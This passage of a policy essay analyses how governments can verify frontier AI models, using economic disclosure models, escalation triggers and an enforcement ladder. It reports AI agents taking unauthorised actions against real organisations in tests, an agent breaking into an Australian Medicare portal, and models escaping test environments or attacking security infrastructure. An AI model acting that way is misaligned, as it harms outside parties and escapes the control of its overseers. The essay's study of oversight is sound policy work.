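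Anthropic reports in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, or twenty times the government institute's 2024 budget. The comparison is between a past budget and planned spending, but it suggests that a government would struggle to hire the same specialists. CAISI can do more with its resources by sharing work, as it did when it and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. It doesn't need to match all of a developer's testing if it can repeat the few tests on which a restriction depends.

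Private auditors could supply more staff. Illinois will require developers to hire their own auditors every year, and the FRONTIER Act would add government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers. But an auditor that depends on Calder for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture would therefore not meet the standard proposed in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

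METR avoids taking fees from companies, but it still depends on them for access and computing. It would be better for the government to charge every frontier developer a levy, choose the auditor itself and change auditors every few years. Calder would still bear the cost but could not replace an auditor that had found something unwelcome.

California's auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as bills with different approaches. The 2025 draft of SB 813 let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the Attorney General's willingness to remove bad certifiers. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would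 publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. Enrolment would help the public see who had audited Heron, but it wouldn't prove that the auditor could judge the quality of a cyber test.

The number of auditors matters as well as their independence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and he contrasts METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks. A small team can still check a few important claims properly, but nobody should present the result as approval of the whole company.

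### Trade secrets, security and delay

Developers object that outsiders could leak valuable information. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that the information companies most want to protect may also be what reviewers need to assess a risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor but also explain why the model misbehaves. As with confidential filings, the risk of leaks is a reason to limit what is published rather than what a verifier sees. The law could let an official outside the company settle disputes over redactions.

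The security objection is stronger. Each additional copy of Heron's weights increases the risk of theft, and government testers can also lose control of a model. In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI points out that the testers had given the agents live internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it.

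The developers' own test environments also failed that summer, so refusing outside tests would not have removed the danger. Government testers could test Heron on Calder's computers without taking a copy of the weights, and could cut the model off from the internet unless the test required a connection. But Calder could watch the test unless officials can make it switch off its logs, as they can in Europe.

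The objection that checking delays releases is stronger when checking starts late. If the agency first sees Heron a week before release, even a good test may hold up the product, and a team that has to build a new test environment could need months. An evaluator who has followed Heron since the middle of its training can do most of the work before Calder is ready to release it. The law could also set the agency a deadline, extended only if Calder supplied the model late or the results came close to a threshold. This would protect Calder from a slow agency, but if the agency has too few testers to meet the deadline, Heron will go on sale unchecked.

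## Why would a developer disclose a result that brings restrictions?

If Calder reports that Heron can attack water systems, it will lose months of sales. If it hides the result and nobody finds out, it loses nothing, and if it never runs the test, it has nothing to hide. Inspectors and auditors make hiding riskier, but they can't repeat every test, so the agency still depends on what developers choose to tell it. A rule that restricts only the developers who report bad results therefore gives them a reason to stay silent, unless they expect to lose more by staying silent than by accepting the delay.

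Economists studied this problem long before it came up in AI, looking at sellers who know their goods are poor and companies that know they have caused a spill.

### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a seller who is forbidden to lie can still mislead buyers by saying nothing. Suppose a box holds up to 100 apples and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. Sellers therefore do best by disclosing the true number. If this always worked, a law against lying would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary.

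In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game, with a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. Suppose several developers have each run Calder's test ten times, and the agency at first assumes that a silent developer's model is about average. Developers with better-than-average results report them. The silent developers' models are now worse on average, so the agency lowers its estimate of them, and the developers with the best remaining results gain by reporting too. This continues until the only developers still silent are those whose models succeeded in all ten attacks, so the agency can infer that result from their silence.

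The argument holds only if developers can't lie, checking costs nothing, and the agency knows that each developer has a result. Milgrom also assumed that the listener could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and didn't explore the case where it can't. The listener must also be able to act on its suspicion. A buyer can refuse to pay for an unlabelled box, but California's Office of Emergency Services can't block a model's release just because its developer has kept quiet.

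Milgrom also considered a listener who can take in only some of the evidence. The speaker then presents the most favourable items, and the listener assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item presented. Suppose the agency has time to read only five of Heron's 40 test results. If Calder chooses them, the agency should expect the five least alarming, so it would learn more by choosing them itself.

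### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers often stay silent despite this argument. Investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has nothing to report. Managers therefore disclose good news and withhold bad news.

An invented example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose every model has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Officials know that three in four developers have measured theirs, but not which ones. In equilibrium, officials treat a silent developer's model as if it scored about 33, and every developer who has measured a lower score stays silent. Half of the silent developers have no result, and their models average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17, so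 the whole group averages about 33. If 24 in 25 developers had measured their scores, the cut-off would fall to about 17, and fewer developers could hide a low score.

Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that this cut-off falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. A register of planned tests would lower the cut-off in the same way, because officials could tell that Calder had a result without knowing what it was.

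Outsiders sometimes find out later that a developer withheld a result. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* describes managers who respond to a leak by revealing that the news is not as bad as people feared, which shows that they already had the information. If a newspaper reported that Heron could attack power grids and Calder then produced a milder result from six months earlier, the agency should ask why it had not seen that result before.

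Calder has a stronger reason to stay silent than the managers Dye studied. Dye excluded "proprietary" information, meaning information whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings, because the reasons for hiding it were obvious. A test result that delays a product is proprietary in this sense.

### How much concealment has to cost

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines when people who have caused harm will report it. Someone who reports is sure to pay a penalty, r, while someone who doesn't has a probability p of being caught and paying a larger penalty, s. People therefore report only if r is no more than p × s. If a company that hides a chemical spill has a one-in-three chance of a $600 million fine, it will report the spill as long as reporting costs it no more than $200 million.

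If the fine for a reported spill equals the fine for an unreported spill multiplied by the chance of detection, the system deters spills as well as one without self-reporting, because the expected penalty is the same. It also saves money because the government doesn't have to investigate companies that have already reported their spills.

Calder faces a similar choice, except that the cost of reporting is a delay. Suppose the delay would cost $200 million, officials discover a hidden result with probability p, and the fine for hiding it is F. Disclosure pays only if:

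p × F ≥ $200 million

California's maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a developer from concealing a result, even if discovery were certain, because the delay from disclosing it would cost $200 million. Europe's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which is enough once the chance of discovery reaches one third.

This version assumes that a developer caught hiding a result pays the fine but avoids the delay. If the agency also restricts Heron, Calder faces both the fine and the delay, and the condition becomes p × (F + $200 million) ≥ $200 million.

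| Fine for hiding the result | Chance of discovery needed if Calder pays only the fine | Chance needed if Calder also suffers the full delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No chance is high enough | 99.5% |
| $200 million | 100% | 50% |
| $600 million | 33% | 25% |
| $2 billion | 10% | 9% |

The column that applies depends on when officials discover the result. If they discover it before Heron's release, Calder suffers the whole delay as well as the fine. If they discover it after a year of sales, Calder may already have earned most of what the delay would have cost it.

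Kaplow and Shavell also allowed for investigations that miss hidden results. If the agency inspects half of all developers and finds a hidden result 60% of the time, p is only 30%. A $600 million fine then has an expected cost of $180 million. If Calder risks nothing else, it comes out $20 million ahead by hiding the result. Investigators can also wrongly accuse a developer that hid nothing, which is a reason to reserve the largest fines for proven intent.

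The agency can raise p without hiring anyone by choosing better whom to inspect. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several kinds of harmful act, investigators most often check people who report no harm. An AI agency would still have to examine alarming reports to design a restriction, but it should direct its surprise inspections at developers that report nothing alarming.

Fines are only part of what Calder could lose. Customers may leave a company that has hidden a danger from them, and if an attacker used Heron against a utility, the hidden test would be strong evidence in a lawsuit. With California's fine and a one-in-three chance of discovery, these other losses would have to reach $599 million for disclosure to make financial sense. Losses that large are plausible for a company whose customers include banks and hospitals, but not for a start-up close to running out of money, because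 a company can't lose more than it has.

Personal penalties work differently from company fines, because the manager who signs a false report may gain a bonus from an early launch and pay none of the fine. The possibility of prison could change that manager's mind even if the company would gain by staying silent. In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the threat of prison for failing to report costs society nothing, because everyone reports and nobody is imprisoned. Existing schemes often weaken this threat. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that when a company earns a lower penalty by reporting itself, the employees involved often escape punishment.

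The model also treats Calder as one person who knows all the numbers. But its engineers may want to report because Heron frightens them, while its executives may underestimate the chance of discovery. The delay would cost Calder much more if a rival were about to launch a similar product. Disclosure also has benefits that the formula leaves out, such as making the agency more likely to believe Calder's next report.

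### Why honesty can't buy a release

Kaplow and Shavell propose a lower penalty for people who report themselves. The agency can't offer this by waiving Heron's delay, because the delay protects the water utilities, and an honest report doesn't make Heron any less able to attack them. If honest reports ended delays, any developer could sell a dangerous model by reporting the danger.

A slow agency encourages concealment, as a low fine does, because a longer delay costs the developer more. The agency can reduce this cost without making the delay less protective. For example, it could guarantee a second test within two weeks, state in advance what would end the restriction, and let Calder sell Heron to the utilities in the meantime. If these steps cut Calder's loss from $200 million to $90 million, then with a $600 million fine, disclosure becomes less expensive than concealment once the chance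 of discovery exceeds 15%, instead of 33%.

Governments could also compensate honest developers for the delay. Kaplow and Shavell note that rewards for truth-telling could improve their model, although such rewards aren't used in practice. For AI, a cash payment would reward companies for building AI models that fail the test. Governments could instead buy access to Heron for the people who have to repair the water systems, which would give Calder some income and the public something in return.

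### Why a duty to disclose needs a duty to test

Suppose Calder thinks there is a 30% chance that a longer test would put Heron over the legal limit. Testing and reporting honestly would cost Calder $60 million on average, plus the cost of the test, while not testing would cost nothing. A higher fine for hiding results doesn't change this comparison. It also discourages testing by developers that might have tested in private and kept the results for their own engineers.

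The law therefore has to require the test as well as the report, and punish skipping the test at least as heavily as hiding the result. Otherwise, Calder will choose whichever offence carries the lighter penalty. If the deadline passes without a result, the agency could treat Heron as over the limit until Calder supplies one. Officials could then assume the worst of a silent developer and act on it, as Grossman's buyers can with a silent seller.

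A duty to test also removes the doubt Dye described. If every developer must run the test by a set date, officials know after that date that Calder either has a result or has broken the law, so they can't mistake it for a developer with nothing to report.

Calder could still run a test designed to find nothing, such as one that gives Heron ten minutes and no tools. The duty therefore has to set a minimum standard for elicitation, which the agency has to update as tools improve. Europe's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods comes closest to this.

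### Safe harbours, confidentiality and whistleblowers

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish someone who meets certain conditions. It should fully protect a developer from punishment for honestly reporting that a model is dangerous. Officials could not use the report to fine Calder or argue that it had been careless, but they could still restrict Heron.

The promise to developers should be narrower for incidents. If Calder left Heron unguarded and it broke into a hospital's computer systems, full immunity for reporting the break-in would weaken Calder's reason to take care. Kaplow and Shavell's approach would reduce Calder's penalty enough to make reporting worthwhile, but would not remove it. The hospital should also keep its right to sue. Otherwise, it would have to absorb its own losses to give Calder an incentive to be honest.

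In both cases, the safe harbour should end when officials learn of the problem from someone else. If it still applies after an inspector has arrived or a journalist has called, Calder can wait and confess only if someone finds out. A developer that reports within days should also get more protection than one that waits for months.

Confidential filing is a weak incentive to disclose on its own. It spares Calder bad publicity and keeps its secrets from competitors, but it doesn't affect the $200 million delay. It also lowers the chance that a hidden result will be discovered, because fewer people can check the report.

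Whistleblower protection makes discovery more likely. Suppose 20 people at Calder know about a hidden result and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 33%, which is roughly the chance of discovery needed for a $600 million fine to deter hiding it. Calder could lower the chance to about 10% by telling only five people. Laws can make this harder by requiring several named employees to sign each test record. Angelucci and Han write that schemes for employees who report are rare, and that existing ones do not address the company's own penalty systematically.

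### Bad news that developers have volunteered

Developers sometimes announce that their own models are dangerous. OpenAI did so when it rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber risk, and Anthropic did so when it announced its Mythos model. But both companies were also telling customers how capable their models were, so these announcements are weak evidence that a company would report a result that only embarrassed it.

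Reports of misbehaviour are more convincing because they are poor advertising. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. These disclosures came after the attack on Hugging Face became public. By then, outsiders had good reason to think that OpenAI had more to report, and Dye's model predicts more disclosure under that condition. OpenAI had also started looking harder for incidents, so its disclosures could have increased even if it was no more willing to report them.

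Searching for incidents is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, which would come to over $180 million a year. A competitor that doesn't search saves that money and has fewer incidents to report.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In one of the incidents OpenAI found, its AI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), while the agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least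 29 days later. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI disclosed its breach of an Australian health department website by email, although the simple model predicts that it would have said nothing. Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents, so there was no specific fine for silence. Discovery was also unlikely. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australian security agencies had not detected the breach, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI must therefore have had a reason to disclose other than avoiding a fine. It was probably concerned about its reputation, since it was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. Some of its staff may also have thought that Australia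 should know.

The model better explains the delay. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That may well be true, but no deadline required the company to report before it had finished. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned it was better to notify people before it had complete information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates.

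The Australian government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. A Services Australia official also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. Governments can have their own reasons to keep bad news quiet, so a law should set deadlines for the agency that receives a report as well as for the developer.

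A legal duty would not have guaranteed a prompt notice either. Services Australia must itself report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit's finding that the agency sent 117 of 165 such reports at least 50 days after learning of the breach, compared with OpenAI's 29 days. Large organisations can be slow to report even when reporting brings no restrictions, and a deadline helps only if someone enforces it.

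The Australian government is considering whether OpenAI broke the law. If it prosecutes OpenAI for a break-in that the government learned about only from the company's email, other developers may conclude that they should keep quiet. A penalty for the delay in reporting between August and September would instead encourage faster reports, but Australia would first need a law that sets a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

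## What should trigger escalation, and what steps should follow?

Calder is more likely to report a bad result if it can predict how the agency will respond. Officials also need to know what to do, because the company, its customers and perhaps a frightened public will all be pressuring them when the report arrives. The law should therefore specify in advance which events trigger a stronger response and how much evidence each response requires.

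### Five triggers and how to game them

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models, before anyone knows what they can do | Small but capable models, and many small models working together | Leave some computation out of the count |
| Measured capability | Models that pass a test of a specific danger | Abilities that nobody tested or that weak elicitation failed to bring out | Test badly |
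| Incidents | Dangers that the tests missed | Models that have not caused harm yet | Define incidents narrowly, or stop looking for them |
| Breaches of duty | Concealment and neglect | Dangerous models from honest developers | Make weak commitments and keep them |
| Speed of progress | Improvement that outpaces safeguards | Dangerous abilities that arrive slowly | Choose a measure that moves slowly |

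Compute is the only one of these that officials can know before training starts, but it is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. Suppose a company spends 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations on training and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on generating data. It crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ only if data generation counts, and that accounting rule has nothing to do with danger. Officials can reasonably use compute to decide who has to test and report, but it is a poor reason to restrict a model.

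Measured capability is a much more direct sign of danger, but using it as a trigger still requires judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the top level, "Critical", in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. To apply this threshold, someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

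Incidents reveal what tests missed, but often too late. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Those signs would not have met a trigger that requires harm to an outsider. The law should also count near misses as triggers, such as Heron leaving its test environment without reaching anyone else's computers.

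Speed is the hardest to measure. Under OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company would advance about three generations before reaching the trigger.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposes shared capability thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values,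 which come from its internal code.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The wait would limit companies to four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, without requiring anyone to measure how fast they are going. A company could try to get around the law by updating its existing model every week and never declaring a new one, so the law would have to define how large an update counts as a new model.

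### Automatic or discretionary?

An automatic trigger leads to a fixed response whenever a condition is met, while a discretionary one lets an official decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automatic rule used inside the company. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This means nobody has to argue for stopping an expensive training run on incomplete evidence, and a mistaken pause is easy to reverse. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the model activity it watches.

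A government could not sensibly ban a product for six months by the same method. Before imposing a long restriction, officials should consider facts that no rule anticipated, such as whether the utilities have already fixed the flaws. But this discretion gives companies a reason to lobby officials. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) warns that decisions based on relationships look politicised even when they aren't.

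The law could combine the two by making short holds automatic and longer ones discretionary. A positive test would start a two-week hold without anyone's approval, so Calder could not lobby to prevent it. The hold would then end unless an official gave written reasons to extend it, which would stop officials from keeping Heron off the market by doing nothing.

### How often a positive test is wrong

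Suppose developers submit 100 models, five of which have a dangerous capability. The agency's test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 32% chance of being dangerous (4.5 out of 14). The agency then gives the flagged models a second, independent test with the same error rates.

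| Results so far | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| One negative | 0.5 | 85.5 | 0.6% |
| One positive | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| One positive, then one negative | 0.45 | 8.55 | 5% |
| Two positives | 4.05 | 0.95 | 81% |

If the agency restricts only models that test positive twice, it restricts about one harmless model instead of nine or ten. But it also misses about one of the five dangerous models, twice as many as with a single test. A model that tests positive and then negative has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as before testing. The agency can let its developer release it, but should watch it more closely than a model that tested negative the first time.

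These figures assume that the tests are independent. If Calder and the verifier both used the same faulty copy of the water utilities' software, a second positive might add nothing and leave the chance of danger at 32%. The figures depend just as much on the share of models that are dangerous to begin with, which nobody knows for real models. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, one positive test would mean a 69% chance of danger.

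How strong the response should be also depends on what it costs. If p is the chance that Heron is dangerous, H is the expected harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the restriction, then restricting Heron is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

Suppose a two-week hold costs $20 million and a long delay costs $200 million. After one positive test, the hold is worthwhile if it would prevent at least $62 million in harm, but the long delay would have to prevent at least $622 million. After two positive tests, that second threshold falls to about $247 million. The agency can therefore justify a short hold with evidence too weak to justify a long delay, and can use the two weeks to run the second test.

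Delaying a release can allow harm that the model could have prevented. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Keeping such a model from everyone would have left those flaws for an attacker to find. But if Calder planned to publish Heron's weights, no later order could recall the copies. The agency should be more willing to delay that kind of release than one through Calder's own servers, which Calder can switch off.

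### The enforcement pyramid

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, legal scholar Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's enforcement options as a pyramid. It rises from persuasion, which the regulator uses most, through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence to permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Companies cooperate at the lower levels partly because they know harsher penalties can follow.

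Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only serious sanction is drastic can rarely use it. Courts, politicians and the public won't accept the closure of a business over a modest offence, and companies know this. Suppose the agency can either send Calder a letter or withdraw Heron, which would cost Calder $2 billion. If Calder sees a one in 1,000 chance of withdrawal for skipping a required test, the threat has an expected cost of $2 million. Honest testing would cost $60 million on average, so Calder skips the test. If the agency could instead hold the release until the result arrived, costing Calder $20 million a fortnight, it would probably do so, and after six weeks Calder would have lost as much by refusing as it expected to lose by testing.

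American law currently lacks intermediate steps. California can impose a small fine but can't restrict a model, while in June 2026 the federal government went straight to an order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. A draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave to lawmakers would have kept this gap. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the draft limited government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. With a trigger that high, officials would have no proportionate response to a 32% chance of danger. Safety advocates objected that the limit would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

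For AI, the pyramid should be changed so that restrictions start at whatever level the evidence about the model supports. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for companies that break rules, but Calder may have a dangerous model without having broken any. If the agency always began with persuasion, Calder could release Heron in good faith before any restriction applied. The ladder below covers restrictions on the model, and its time limits are illustrative.

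| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A gap in a report or a warning sign | Agency staff | 7 days to answer | A complete answer |
| Further testing | One positive test, a near miss or a missing result | Head of testing | 14 days | A negative result, followed by closer monitoring |
| Conditions, such as stronger security for the weights | One positive test and a weakness that the condition would fix | Agency director | 60 days, renewable | Proof that the fix works |
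| Limited access for vetted users | One positive test and a clear benefit to defenders | Agency director | 60 days, renewable | Safeguards that outside testers can't get past |
| Time-limited delay | One positive test or a missing required result | Automatic at first; the director can extend it | 14 days, with one extension | A negative second test, or the missing result |
| Restriction on who may use the model, including inside the company | Two independent positive tests | Agency director, subject to appeal | 90 days; renewal needs a new finding | Repairs by defenders, or safeguards that hold |
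| Withdrawal from existing users | Two positive tests, plus failed safeguards or actual harm | Agency director, with prompt confirmation by a court | 90 days; renewal needs a new finding | A repaired version that passes the same tests |

Officials can combine steps or skip them. After the first positive test on Heron, they might order a second test, delay the public release and let the utilities' engineers use the model in the meantime. If Heron were already attacking a hospital, they should order access cut off before any second test, and let the order lapse within days unless they could justify it.

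A missing test result justifies delaying release until the result is available, so the limit of one extension should apply only after a positive test. Otherwise Calder could refuse to test Heron, wait four weeks and release it.

Even the milder steps have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tightened its safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, it warned users that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including some with no apparent link to cybersecurity. The agency should therefore review conditions and limited access on a fixed date too.

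### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still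 on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI began releasing Astra, at first limiting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

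OpenAI acted well in one important respect by tightening its controls 25 days before it was sure. A trigger that required certainty would have left Astra under the old controls for most of August. OpenAI also followed an inexpensive test with a more thorough one before it settled on a rating.

But OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. It also had not prepared its response in time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company hadn't worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after it first raised the alarm about Astra.

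OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the threshold, chose the new safeguards and judged them good enough. Under the framework, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. The framework did not require OpenAI to get outside agreement before release. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra never did. AISI later used a different test and found that Astra sometimes attacked without authorisation.

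Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and remain more protective than the rival, but the safeguards it has to maintain still depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

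### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that if Anthropic stops and an equally advanced rival doesn't, the dangerous capability arrives at about the same time, from a company that may be less careful. But the pledge now no longer applies in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

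Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic delayed a whole training run with no pledge in force, while OpenAI only partly kept its promise to halt, so a written commitment seems to be a weak guide to what a company will do. But outsiders still can't rely on a delay that the company can end whenever it likes.

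Both companies say they would accept stricter limits if their rivals had to do the same. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, and News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. These statements suit both companies, since a shared rule also slows their competitors, but they are consistent with what happened to Anthropic's pledge and support putting the trigger in law.

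### Should the government check every frontier model before release?

Sexton argues that the government should regulate the release of frontier models, as it already regulates cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. He says the White House already decides which models reach the market, but without a fixed process. The FRONTIER Act would not fully solve this, because it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. He wants temporary, reversible decisions, early access for the defenders of critical infrastructure, and at least $100 million a year for CAISI, which has $15 million.

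Amodei also wants government-approved tests and audits that could block a release. Others consider that too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would need its own trigger, and it is harder to test whether AI is too powerful to control than whether it can break into a water system.

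Sexton acknowledges that vetting has drawbacks. Companies release new models every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. A president who controls releases could use that power for reasons other than safety. Private verifiers might be faster and more independent of the White House, but they could become rubber stamps if the developers pay them. If an agency blocked every model after one positive test, about two in three blocks would be false alarms at the error rates above. Vetting before release also misses models that companies keep for internal use, so some checks have to take place during training.

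Ball and Ramakrishnan object to fixed thresholds, arguing that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, when they may first appear. Such thresholds also discourage testing. They prefer a spending test, which might start at $1 billion a year. Capability tests also go out of date. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, that test could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model.

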